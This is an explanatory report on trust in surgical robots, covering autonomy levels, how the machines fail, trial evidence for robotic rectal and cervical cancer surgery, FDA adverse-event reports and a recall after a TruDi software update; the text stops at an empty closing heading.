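# Trust in surgical robots: how much the evidence supports and what misplaced trust costs

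## What is a surgical robot, and what does it mean to trust one the right amount?

A surgical robot is a machine with computer-controlled motors that hold, position or move a surgical instrument in a patient's body. Surgeons first used one in 1985, when they performed a brain operation with the help of an industrial arm called the PUMA 560. In the early 1990s, the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first surgical robot for sale, an arm called AESOP that held the camera during keyhole surgery. The best-known surgical robot today is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons had used it in more than 14 million operations by 2025, according to *SAGES tool for assessing robotic surgery systems (STARSS)* (Cha, Fuller and colleagues, 2025), an American surgical society's checklist for comparing such machines.

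Surgical robots work in very different ways. With a da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, and the instruments move only when she moves her fingers. With the TSolution One, a robot for hip and knee replacement, the surgeon approves a plan, starts the machine and watches while it mills away the bone. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses these two machines to show the wide range in current practice. A da Vinci patient is mostly trusting the surgeon's hands, while a TSolution One patient also has to trust a scan, a set of measurements and a cutting program.

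### Trust, reliance and reliability

The usual definition of trust in automation research comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of work on how people come to depend on machines. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter. A trainee practising stitches on a silicone pad loses nothing if the robot stalls, so trust is hardly involved. A patient under anaesthetic could be seriously harmed, and nobody can guarantee the outcome.

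Reliance is an action, while trust is an attitude. According to Lee and See, people's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes an intention, which they act on if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. A surgeon may think highly of a robot but still operate by hand because setting it up would take too long. People also consent to robotic surgery despite having doubts, because the only surgeon within reach uses a robot. The number of robotic operations in a country is therefore a poor measure of how much people trust the robots.

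Reliability, unlike trust, is a property of the machine. It is how often the machine does its task without failure under stated conditions, and those conditions are easy to forget. If a bone mill succeeds in 99 of 100 ordinary hips, that is little evidence of how reliable it is in hips that already contain metal screws.

A graph with reliability along the bottom and trust up the side, both running from 0 to 1, shows how the two should relate. Calibrated trust is the diagonal, where a person expects exactly as much of the machine as it delivers. Above the line is overtrust, and below it is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper mill operators who rejected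 automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Trust data are hard to place on the graph. Questionnaires record trust as a score, such as 5 out of 7, and there is no agreed way to convert that score into an expected failure rate, so a survey alone cannot show that a person overtrusts a robot. The graph also makes it hard to distinguish the values that matter most in surgery. Reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 appear at almost the same point, even though 0.99 means ten failures in a thousand operations and 0.999 means one.

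Trust can match a robot's reliability at one level and be wrong at others, so Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon's trust *T* follows the line *T* = 0.72 + 0.2*R*, where *R* is the robot's reliability. For a robot with *R* = 0.9, her trust is also 0.9. She overtrusts a worse robot with *R* = 0.7, because her trust falls only to 0.86, and undertrusts a better one with *R* = 0.99, because her trust rises only to about 0.92. A test with only the first robot would not reveal that the slope of her line is 0.2, when calibration across all levels of reliability requires a slope of 1.

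Trust also has to attach to the right thing, which Lee and See call specificity. A surgeon whose trust is functionally specific might be confident in a robot's arms but wary of its stapler. If her trust is also temporally specific, it drops when somebody knocks a tracking marker during the operation and recovers once the team has measured again. Most patients can't make these distinctions, because they form one opinion of "the robot" before the operation and are unconscious during it.

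Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine does and has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (whether it is doing a job its designers intended). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Purpose is probably the easiest to overlook in a hospital. Cha and colleagues listed the da Vinci SP, a model that works through a single cut, as cleared for urology and for throat surgery through the mouth but not for general keyhole surgery. Good results in the two cleared uses would be weak grounds for relying on it in general keyhole surgery.

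Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" here. They hold that people trust one another but merely rely on machines, because a machine can fail us but cannot betray us. Lee and See's collection of definitions includes two from a 1983 work by Barber: the expectation of technically competent performance, and the expectation that others will honour a duty to put our interests above their own. A robot can satisfy the first, but the second seems out of place because a robot has no interests or duties. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites work by Malle and Ullman in which people's trust in robots includes judgements of character as well as capability. That is evidence about how people think, however, and a philosopher who holds the strict view can answer that those people are mistaken. The disagreement is over whether trust requires a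 trusted party that can have obligations. Lee and See's definition does not require this, and it is useful for surgery because it applies the moral expectation only to the people involved. If a surgeon conceals that she is performing her first robotic operation, her patient can complain of betrayal. A patient whose robot stalled has a different complaint, though it may become one of betrayal if the hospital had skipped the maintenance.

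### How much the robot does by itself

What people trust a surgical robot to do depends on how the work is divided between surgeon and robot. An international technical report on medical equipment divides control into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result (described in Nagy and Haidegger, 2022, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*). A simpler scale, proposed by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) in *Medical robotics*, has become more popular. It has six levels of autonomy for medical robots, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

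| Level | Division of work | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot only follows the user's commands | Remote-controlled instruments that scale down the surgeon's movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control and the robot guides or restrains her | An arm that resists when the blade reaches a set boundary |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and the robot carries it out | The surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
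| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, the surgeon chooses or approves, the robot carries it out | Planning and milling the cavity for a hip implant |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | No human needed | A "robotic surgeon" that can perform an entire operation |

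Yang and colleagues illustrated Level 3 with a powered artificial leg. The bone-milling example comes from Lee and colleagues. In 2017, Yang and colleagues described Level 5 as "in the realm of science fiction". At Level 1, the surgeon performs all four functions, with some help in executing and monitoring. At Level 2, the robot executes a task that she has specified. At Level 3, it also generates options, and at Level 4 it selects among them, subject to her approval.

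Researchers disagree about where some robots belong on the scale. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at Level 0. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without a robot and put the same machines at Level 1, because they count filtering out tremor as assistance. They put the Senhance, a remote-controlled robot that can steer its own camera, at Level 2, while Cha and colleagues put it at Level 1. The SIMMILR-4 study of liver surgery (2025) argues that the da Vinci's stapler and the operating table that moves with the robot already go beyond Level 1.

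Opinions differ about bone milling too. Lee and colleagues rate it at Level 3, whereas Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate it at Level 4, together with laser surgery for short sight, because the machine removes the tissue, not the surgeon's hand. Level 3 fits the definitions better. A Level 4 robot has to select the plan itself and adjust it during the operation, and Gumbs and colleagues concede that the autonomy they describe is programmed, not learned. But they are right on the wider point that surgeons have for years let machines cut living tissue without a hand on the tool.

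With those caveats, the best count of robots by level is still the one by Lee and colleagues. They screened 37,981 records in FDA databases for the years 2015 to 2023 and found 49 distinct surgical robots. Of these, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, with none higher. The three at Level 3 were the TSolution One, a robot that plans prostate biopsies and positions the needle guide, and a hair-transplant robot. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical testing data: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The Level 1 robots, which leave the most to the surgeon, thus came to market with the least published testing on patients, which makes sense only if safety depends mostly on the surgeon's skill.

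No newer count by level seems to exist. Prat, Francos and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, still used the 2024 figures in September. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026), a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 50 robotic systems with FDA authorisation but does not divide them by level. The split has probably not changed much. MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026* (2026) names Medtronic and CMR Surgical as the companies that gained clearances in December 2025, and both make robots that a surgeon controls from a console. Experimental robots have reached higher levels in laboratories.

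A level describes who does what but does not measure reliability, so a Level 3 machine that does one narrow job well may deserve more trust than a Level 1 machine in inexperienced hands. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that risk depends on the procedure. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends replacing the single level with separate descriptions of what the robot can do, what its software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends documenting each automated function's operating conditions, ways of failing, plan for handing control back and required kind of supervisor. This would put Lee and See's functional specificity into a form that surgeons could read.

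### How the robots in clinical use work, and how they fail

The most familiar kind of surgical robot is a set of remote-controlled instruments. The team passes a camera and the instruments through small cuts and attaches them to the robot's arms. The surgeon views a magnified three-dimensional picture at a console and controls the instruments with finger loops or handles. Sensors track her hand movements, and a computer filters out tremor and scales the movements down, so that three centimetres at the console might become one centimetre at the instrument's tip. Motors then move the instrument, whose wrist bends inside the body. Engineers call this a leader–follower arrangement, and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes the da Vinci as its most established example.

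Some of a surgical robot's failures are mechanical. Cha and colleagues list laboratory tests for arm accuracy, instrument accuracy, latency (the delay between the surgeon's hand movement and the instrument's) and droop (the sagging of an arm that should hold still), any of which could go wrong during an operation. If an arm stops or the picture disappears, the team has to remove the instruments and finish another way. Other failures arise between the surgeon and the machine. The older da Vinci models transmit no sense of force, so the surgeon judges by eye how hard she is pulling on a stitch or a loop of bowel; the da Vinci 5 adds force feedback. A surgeon at a closed console also can't exchange the gestures and glances that a surgical team normally uses to coordinate. Mechanical reliability doesn't prevent errors of judgment either, because a robot in perfect order reproduces a badly judged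 cut as precisely as a good one.

Bone-cutting arms that enforce a boundary, such as Stryker's Mako for hip and knee replacement, leave the tool in the surgeon's hand. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The team scans the joint and builds a three-dimensional model of the bone.
2. The surgeon plans on the model where the implant will sit and how much bone has to go.
3. In the operating room she fixes tracking markers to the bone and touches a series of points on its surface with a probe. The computer fits the model to those points, a step that surgeons call registration.
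4. She guides the cutting tool, which is mounted on the arm. Inside the planned region it moves freely. At the edge, the motors push back.

The danger is a boundary in the wrong place. If a marker shifts after registration, or the surgeon touched the wrong points during it, the model and the real bone don't line up. The arm still resists just as firmly, so the surgeon can't feel the error. The model also includes only what the team put into it. A model of bone leaves out nerves and ligaments, so the boundary protects them only where they happen to lie beyond it. Registration errors also affect robots for spinal and brain surgery, such as Mazor and ROSA, which use images to guide the surgeon along a preset path. An error in registration shifts the whole path.

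Some surgical robots guide the surgeon's hand, and others do the cutting themselves. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes both kinds in dentistry. With the first, the dentist holds the handpiece throughout while the robot steadies it and restrains its movement. With the second, the robot drills the hole in the jaw according to the plan, and the dentist supervises. Some robots that drill need the dentist to place the arm in the mouth first, while others move to the site on their own once the dentist has defined the path in and out.

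Robots that execute a plan can mill bone, remove prostate tissue and harvest hair for transplantation. In bone milling, as Gumbs and colleagues describe it, the surgeon validates the plan and registers the anatomy, and the robot then removes bone in a programmed sequence until the cavity is ready for the implant. The surgeon watches the monitor and the cutter throughout. With the AquaBeam robot, which treats an enlarged prostate, the urologist views the gland through a scope and by ultrasound and completes a map of the tissue to remove. A robotically controlled jet of water then removes it without heat. The ARTAS robot harvests hair. Its cameras track each follicle, its software corrects for the patient's movements, and its arm lines up the tool with the hair at the calculated angle before taking the follicle out.

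A machine of this kind can carry out its program perfectly and still injure the patient. The plan may be wrong. If a line on the ultrasound image is a few millimetres too far out, the water jet will cut into tissue that should stay. Registration can also be wrong, as with the boundary arms, but here no surgeon is holding the tool who might feel that the bone is unexpectedly hard or soft. The patient may also shift after the measurements. How much harm an error does depends on how often the machine takes new measurements. In hair harvesting, the robot takes a new image for each follicle, so one misjudged angle ruins one graft, whereas in hip surgery a registration error at the start affects the entire cavity. The last safeguard is the supervisor, and people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to check it too little. Psychologists call this complacency. Automation bias is the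 related habit of following a machine's output in place of one's own judgement, even when the machine is wrong.

Cameras that follow the instruments are the mildest case. In keyhole surgery somebody has to keep the camera pointed at the work. An automatic system does this by repeatedly finding the instrument tips, either from the positions of the robot's joints or by recognising them in the picture, measuring how far they are from where they should appear, and moving the camera to correct the difference. The Senhance offers automatic camera control in clinical use and can also steer the camera by the surgeon's eye movements. Most of the more ambitious versions are still being tested in the laboratory. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robotic assistants, about 70 per cent of them on camera guidance, and all were done in a simulator,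 on a model or on tissue outside a living body. In one of these studies, on animal or human tissue, the instruments were out of view for much less of the time when the camera tracked them than when it was controlled manually. The procedure took about as long either way, and less experienced surgeons benefited most from the tracking.

Such a camera fails when smoke, blood or tissue hides the instrument tips, or when it keeps the instruments in the centre while the surgeon wants to look at a bleeding vessel to one side. The second problem arises partly because surgeons differ in how they like to see the field. Colan and colleagues found difficulties of this sort in 20 of the 32 studies. The surgeon notices these failures at once because they affect the picture she is watching. In a knee operation, she may not discover a misplaced boundary until the implant does not fit, or until she sees an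 X-ray afterwards. People can learn from failures only if they notice them, so this difference probably matters as much for calibrating trust as the level of autonomy does.

### Whose trust, and in what

"I trust the robot" therefore means something different for each kind of machine. For a da Vinci, it means that the instruments will follow the surgeon's hands promptly and predictably, but it doesn't cover the surgeon's skill. For a boundary arm, it means that the boundary is where the plan put it. For a plan-executing machine, it means more, because the plan, the registration and the cutting must each be right in turn. If each went right in 99 cases out of 100, independently of the others, all three would go right in only about 97 (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970). For a camera, it means only that the right thing will stay in view, with a surgeon ready to take over when it doesn't.

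Trusting the robot also means different things for different people. The patient bears the physical harm and has the least information. Her only act of reliance is to consent, and after that she can neither watch nor intervene. She has seldom seen the robot's record, so her trust in it mostly comes second-hand from the surgeon and the hospital. Lee and See describe a similar kind of trust in engineers, which is based on the profession's education and regulation rather than on knowledge of the individual's ability. Such trust is sensible provided that someone the patient relies on, directly or indirectly, has looked at the evidence.

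The surgeon is much better placed, since she sees the machine work and can stop it, but her trust needs to change from minute to minute. For example, she may have to decide whether to accept the boundary in a knee after an assistant has leaned on the marker. She also has a personal stake, because the FDA's approach, as Lee and colleagues describe it, holds her responsible for the safety of the procedure. A King's College London study, summarised in the Health Research Authority's *Trustworthy Human-Robot Teams Version 1*, set out to film robotic operations and to treat trust as something that surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists achieve together as they work. On that view, a nurse who notices a loose cable and feels able to speak up helps make the robot trustworthy.

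A hospital relies on a surgical robot when it buys one and through the years of maintenance, training and scheduling that follow. The da Vinci models that Cha and colleagues compare cost between about half a million and two and a half million dollars. A surgeon may handle an occasional stoppage in minutes, but the hospital may notice a pattern because it sees every surgeon's cases. It has reason to ask about averages, how new surgeons fare in their first operations and how quickly the manufacturer sends an engineer. Having spent the money, it also has a motive to keep the robot busy, however reliable it is.

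The regulator has to decide from documents, without using the robot, whether its benefits outweigh its risks across all the patients it might treat and all the surgeons who might use it, including surgeons less skilled than those who took part in the tests. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the surgeon has direct and continuous control. That description suits a da Vinci well but is a poor fit for a bone mill. The agency has begun to address this difference. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on how to weigh the benefits and risks of robots that act on their own or are controlled remotely.

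## How safe are the robots that surgeons control?

Evidence on the safety of robots like the da Vinci comes mainly from accident reports and from clinical trials that compare how patients fare after robotic and other surgery. The trials suggest that in the first weeks after an operation, robotic surgery is about as safe as keyhole surgery without a robot. One large trial also found fewer recurrences of rectal cancer after robotic surgery. For early cervical cancer, surgeons had been using keyhole surgery, with or without a robot, for years before it turned out to be worse than open surgery. The manufacturer's records indicate that faults seldom stop an operation, but nobody can work out from accident reports how often a robot injures a patient.

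### Why fair comparisons are hard

The da Vinci robot is a tool for keyhole surgery (laparoscopy), which is done through small cuts. A study can compare it with keyhole surgery by hand or with open surgery, in which the surgeon makes one large cut. Patients tend to go home sooner after any kind of keyhole surgery, so a benefit found in a comparison with open surgery may come from the small cuts rather than the robot.

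Outside a trial, surgeons don't assign patients to robotic surgery at random. A surgeon may choose the robot for a man with a narrow pelvis, where hand-held instruments are awkward, or avoid it for a frail patient who shouldn't spend longer under anaesthetic. Surgeons who take up robots may also be busier or more skilled than their colleagues. *Lower conversion rate with robotic assisted rectal resections compared with conventional laparoscopy*, a Norwegian study of 1,284 patients with rectal cancer, counted conversions, in which the surgeon abandons the keyhole approach and opens the abdomen. Surgeons converted 2.1 per cent of robotic operations and 9.6 per cent of conventional keyhole operations. In ROLARR, an international trial that assigned patients at random, the figures were 8.1 and 12.2 per cent, a much smaller gap. The Norwegian researchers adjusted for the differences between patients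 that their registries recorded, but they could not adjust for differences that the registries left out.

A bigger sample doesn't solve this problem. *New meta-analysis shows statistically significant improvements in patient outcomes* (2026), a press release from Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci robot, describes a study that pooled data from more than 14 million cases across 13 benign conditions. Patients who had robotic surgery left hospital sooner and went back to work faster than those who had keyhole or open surgery. With so many cases, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if healthier patients were more likely to have robotic surgery, the results could favour it even if it had no real benefit.

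Surgeons' results improve as they practise a new technique, an effect called the learning curve. A trial that starts soon after hospitals buy their first robots therefore compares beginners with the robot to experts in the old method. If the trial shows no difference, the robot may have no advantage, or it may have one that the surgeons could not yet use.

### Rectal cancer

The ROLARR trial, whose main result came out in 2017, shows how much the learning curve can matter. Researchers at 29 sites in 10 countries assigned 471 patients to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) explains that the trial balanced the two groups among each surgeon's patients, so every surgeon had to perform both kinds of operation. This largely removes the worry that the robot's results could look better because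 better surgeons prefer to use it.

In the ROLARR trial, surgeons converted 19 of 236 robotic operations and 28 of 230 keyhole operations to open surgery. The odds of conversion were 19 to 217 with the robot and 28 to 202 without it, an odds ratio of about 0.63. After adjustment for the surgeon and for patients' characteristics, the ratio was 0.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.21. The data are therefore consistent with the robot cutting the odds of conversion by about two-thirds or raising them by about a fifth. The trial neither showed nor ruled out a halving of the odds, which the trial team had decided in advance was the smallest difference that would matter clinically.

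To take part, a surgeon needed to have done at least 30 keyhole or robotic operations for rectal cancer, of which only 10 had to be robotic. Many of the hospitals had acquired their first robot at about the time they joined. Corrigan and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, planned in advance, in which the robot's effect could vary with the surgeon's experience. For a surgeon with 91 previous keyhole operations, the median in the trial, they estimated:

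| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds ratio for conversion (robot against keyhole) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

In all three rows, the ratio is roughly 28 divided by the surgeon's number of previous robotic operations, so it halves each time that number doubles. On these figures, the robot gives a patient no benefit in this respect if the surgeon has done 30 robotic operations, but a large benefit if the surgeon has done 100.

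The whole trial had only 47 conversions, so a few unusual cases could shift the estimates. The trial also did not randomize surgeons' experience, and those with 100 robotic operations may simply have been better surgeons all round. If so, they should also have converted fewer of their ordinary keyhole operations. Corrigan and colleagues found no sign that they did, which is some evidence against that explanation.

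*What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?*, a 2025 appraisal of trials in several specialties, reports that the two groups in ROLARR had similar complication rates and the same proportion of deaths within 30 days, 0.9 per cent. The robotic operations took longer and cost about 1,100 dollars more each.

The strongest evidence in favour of the robot comes from REAL, a trial at 11 Chinese centres in patients with cancer of the middle or lower rectum. The team randomised 1,240 patients and analysed 1,171. According to BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023), a summary of the early results, 16.2 per cent of patients had complications after robotic surgery and 23.1 per cent after keyhole surgery. Pathologists found cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, a sign that some may remain, in 4.0 per cent of the robotic group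 and 7.2 per cent of the keyhole group.

The long-term results followed in 2025. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer*, a review from October 2026, reports that within three years the cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6 per cent of the robotic group and 4.0 per cent of the keyhole group, or roughly one fewer local recurrence for every 42 patients treated robotically. Unlike the early findings, this was the outcome the investigators had designed the trial to test. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recurrence over time, ran from 0.22 to 0.92, so the benefit could be large or quite small.

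REAL doesn't contradict ROLARR, because the two trials were designed to test different things. ROLARR's main measure was conversion, and *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, an appraisal of the evidence, notes that ROLARR lacked the statistical power to detect differences in cancer outcomes. At REAL's rates, a trial of ROLARR's size would have about four local recurrences with the robot and nine without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. COLRAR, a smaller South Korean trial, is less informative because it closed early for lack of patients. Among its 295 patients, the robot did not significantly improve the completeness of the removed tissue.

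It is less clear that ordinary hospitals can match REAL's results. *Short-term outcomes in robotic-assisted versus conventional laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer*, a 2026 population-based study of nearly 6,000 patients, found fewer conversions to open surgery with the robot (9.1 against 16.1 per cent). But pathologists found cancer at the edge of the removed tissue about equally often in both groups, and the robotic specimens were less often complete. Surgeons may have used the robot for the harder tumours. The robot's advantage in REAL may also depend on a level of skill that most hospitals don't have.

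Pooled studies show similar short-term results. *Perioperative outcomes of robotic-assisted vs. conventional laparoscopy for colorectal cancer resection*, a systematic review from 2026, combined 12 studies of rectal surgery and found 56 per cent fewer conversions to open surgery with the robot. Complication rates, compared in 11 studies, were practically the same (risk ratio 0.98). None of these measures shows whether patients later regretted the operation, as some men do after prostate surgery.

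Trials of many other operations are small. *Robotic surgery in gastrointestinal cancers* reports a 2026 trial that divided 135 patients among three types of cancer surgery. That left about 20 in each group, so the trial could easily miss a serious problem. Surgeons converted one of 24 robotic rectal operations, and the confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.1 to 21 per cent.

### Cervical cancer

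Surgeons treat early cervical cancer with radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and the tissue around it. NEJM Journal Watch notes that keyhole methods had largely replaced the open operation by the 2010s. The LACC trial compared the two. The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy* reports that 33 centres worldwide randomly assigned 631 women between 2008 and 2017, 319 to keyhole and 312 to open surgery. In the keyhole group, 84.4 per cent had ordinary laparoscopy and 15.6 per cent, about 50 women, had robotic surgery.

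After four and a half years, 96.5 per cent of the women in the open group were alive and free of cancer, against 86.0 per cent in the keyhole group. The investigators stopped the trial early, and the results appeared in 2018. Ramirez and Coleman (2024) published the final analysis of overall survival in *LACC Trial*. Houston Methodist's *Laparotomy Superior to Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomies* reports that this analysis confirmed that open surgery should be the standard.

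LACC provides little evidence about robots in particular, although it is often cited against them. Results were similar with and without the robot, but only about 50 patients had robotic surgery, so the comparison could have missed a considerable difference. The trial does show how surgeons can come to overtrust a technique in good faith. The advantages of keyhole surgery, such as a quicker recovery, appear within days, while recurrences appear over years and each surgeon sees only a few. On LACC's figures, a surgeon who operated on ten such women a year could expect one or two of them to relapse or die within four and a half years after keyhole surgery, and none or one after open surgery. She could not have noticed that difference from her own patients. Concern about late cancer results is also behind the dispute over clearing robots for mastectomy.

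No trial comparing robotic with open surgery for cervical cancer seems to have reported results yet. *ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao and Walker, 2025) describes an American-led trial that will compare the share of women in each group who are alive and free of disease after three years. Its registry entry, GOG Foundation's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*, lists it as still recruiting towards a target of 840 women and due to finish in August 2028. A Swedish-led trial of 800 women was also recruiting in July 2025, according to its registry entry, Karolinska Institutet's *Robot-assisted Approach to Cervical Cancer*. Until one of these trials has results, there is no good evidence that robotic surgery is as safe as open surgery for women with early cervical cancer.

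### Accident reports

Trials with a few hundred patients rarely record a snapped instrument or a robot arm that moves on its own, so researchers look for these events in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse event reports. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to it, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, wrote a program to search 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports about robots for keyhole surgery, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. In 1,557 reports, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and the team usually had to stop and search for them. Another 1,111 reports described electrical sparks or damaged tip covers, with 193 injuries, such as burns. In 1,078 reports, an instrument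 did something the surgeon had not commanded, or failed to respond. Of those reports, 52 involved an injury and two involved a death.

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), the newest large analysis, covers January 2015 to June 2025. It found 66,651 reports against an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. That is 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 of injuries and 3.1 of deaths.

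FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using these numbers to measure how often events happen, to follow changes over time or to compare devices. One reason is that many events go unreported. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in an average of 3 per cent of robotic operations, whereas the MAUDE reports amounted to 0.46 per cent.

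Reporting habits also change. Between 2006 and 2013, the yearly number of reports grew about 32-fold while the number of operations grew tenfold. This may be partly because in 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and because press coverage in early 2013 prompted more reports. Manufacturers have less freedom to leave out injuries and deaths, and the number reported per operation stayed roughly level from 2007.

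A report doesn't establish a cause either. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 death reports, in which the reporters attributed 43 deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery, ten to the patient's prior health and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports gave too little information to identify a cause.

Finally, MAUDE doesn't contain the number of operations, so researchers have to find it elsewhere, and sometimes they can't. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, a 2026 study of joint-replacement robots such as the Mako, found 140 reports to the Australian regulator between 2012 and 2025. Usable counts of operations existed for only two of those years, so the study gives no rate over time.

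Comparing injury rates between robots can mislead even when the number of operations is known. Hsieh and Huang found that reports of injury were 30 times as frequent, per operation, for the single-cut da Vinci SP as for the standard X and Xi models. The SP may be more dangerous, but it is also newer, and surgeons use it for a different mix of operations. The mix matters a great deal. In the data of Alemzadeh and colleagues, reported deaths per operation were nine times as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery.

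### A rough rate, and how far it could be out

Adding Hsieh and Huang's injuries and deaths gives 55.2 + 3.1 = 58.3 per 100,000 operations, or about one in 1,700. For that to be the true rate of harm from the robot, four things would have to hold:

- somebody reported every injury and death;
- each report described a different patient;
- the robot caused the harm in every case;
- the estimate of 15.9 million operations is right.

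Mechanical reliability is the easiest part of safety to test, because the manufacturer keeps its own records. Marco Paciotti, a urologist at Humanitas University in Milan, analysed those records for all 1,835,192 operations with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. His results, given in a conference report (Pham 2025, *AUA 2025*), are reassuring. The system generated at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45 per cent of operations. Teams abandoned 0.07 per cent of operations and converted 0.05 per cent to another method, so at least 95 per cent of the operations with an alert still finished with the robot.

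Paciotti's figures suggest that MAUDE misses many events. They amount to 70 abandoned and 50 converted operations per 100,000, while Hsieh and Huang found 2.1 and 21.8 in MAUDE. The two sets of figures cover different years and may use different definitions, for example of whether an operation cancelled before the first cut counts as abandoned. Taken at face value, though, they imply that MAUDE missed more than half of the conversions and 97 per cent of the abandoned operations. The rate of injuries and deaths would be about one in 750 operations if MAUDE missed them as often as conversions, and about one in 50 if it missed them as often as abandoned operations. The lower rate is more plausible because manufacturers must by law report deaths and serious injuries.

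The third assumption has the opposite effect, because surgery can injure people even when the robot plays no part in the injury. The figure of one in 1,700 could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the reports alone.

This rate also shouldn't be compared with the earlier one to judge whether robots have become safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues found a higher rate, 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, but they divided by American operations only. Hsieh and Huang's 15.9 million seems to be a worldwide total, since Intuitive (2026) counted about 2.7 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2024 alone. If hospitals abroad report fewer of their accidents to the American regulator, including their operations would lower the rate even if safety hadn't changed.

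### When an update changes the machine

All these figures are based on a single record for each device, but software updates can change the device. Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room* (2026), republished by Tuoi Tre News, describes one such case, the TruDi Navigation System. TruDi is guidance software rather than a robot, and it shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, and the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

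At least ten people suffered injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the claims. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

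Integra is right that the reports are limited as evidence. The yearly rate rose roughly ninefold, from eight reports in three years to a hundred in four, but if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate could have risen that much without any change in the device's safety. Several reports can also describe the same incident, and lawsuits encourage people to file more reports.

A recall record provides firmer evidence that an update introduced a fault. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) states that after the update to version 2.3.1, the screen could show the tip of a curette, an instrument for scraping tissue, in the wrong place. The possible consequences included a leak of brain fluid, damage to sight and damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA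 listed the cause as "Software Design Change". Its record doesn't mention AI, and the fault doesn't obviously explain the two strokes, which followed operations with an inflatable balloon. Still, a surgeon who had good reason to trust the display after several years of use would have had little reason to trust it after the update, and nothing on the screen would have warned her of the change.

### The device or the surgeon

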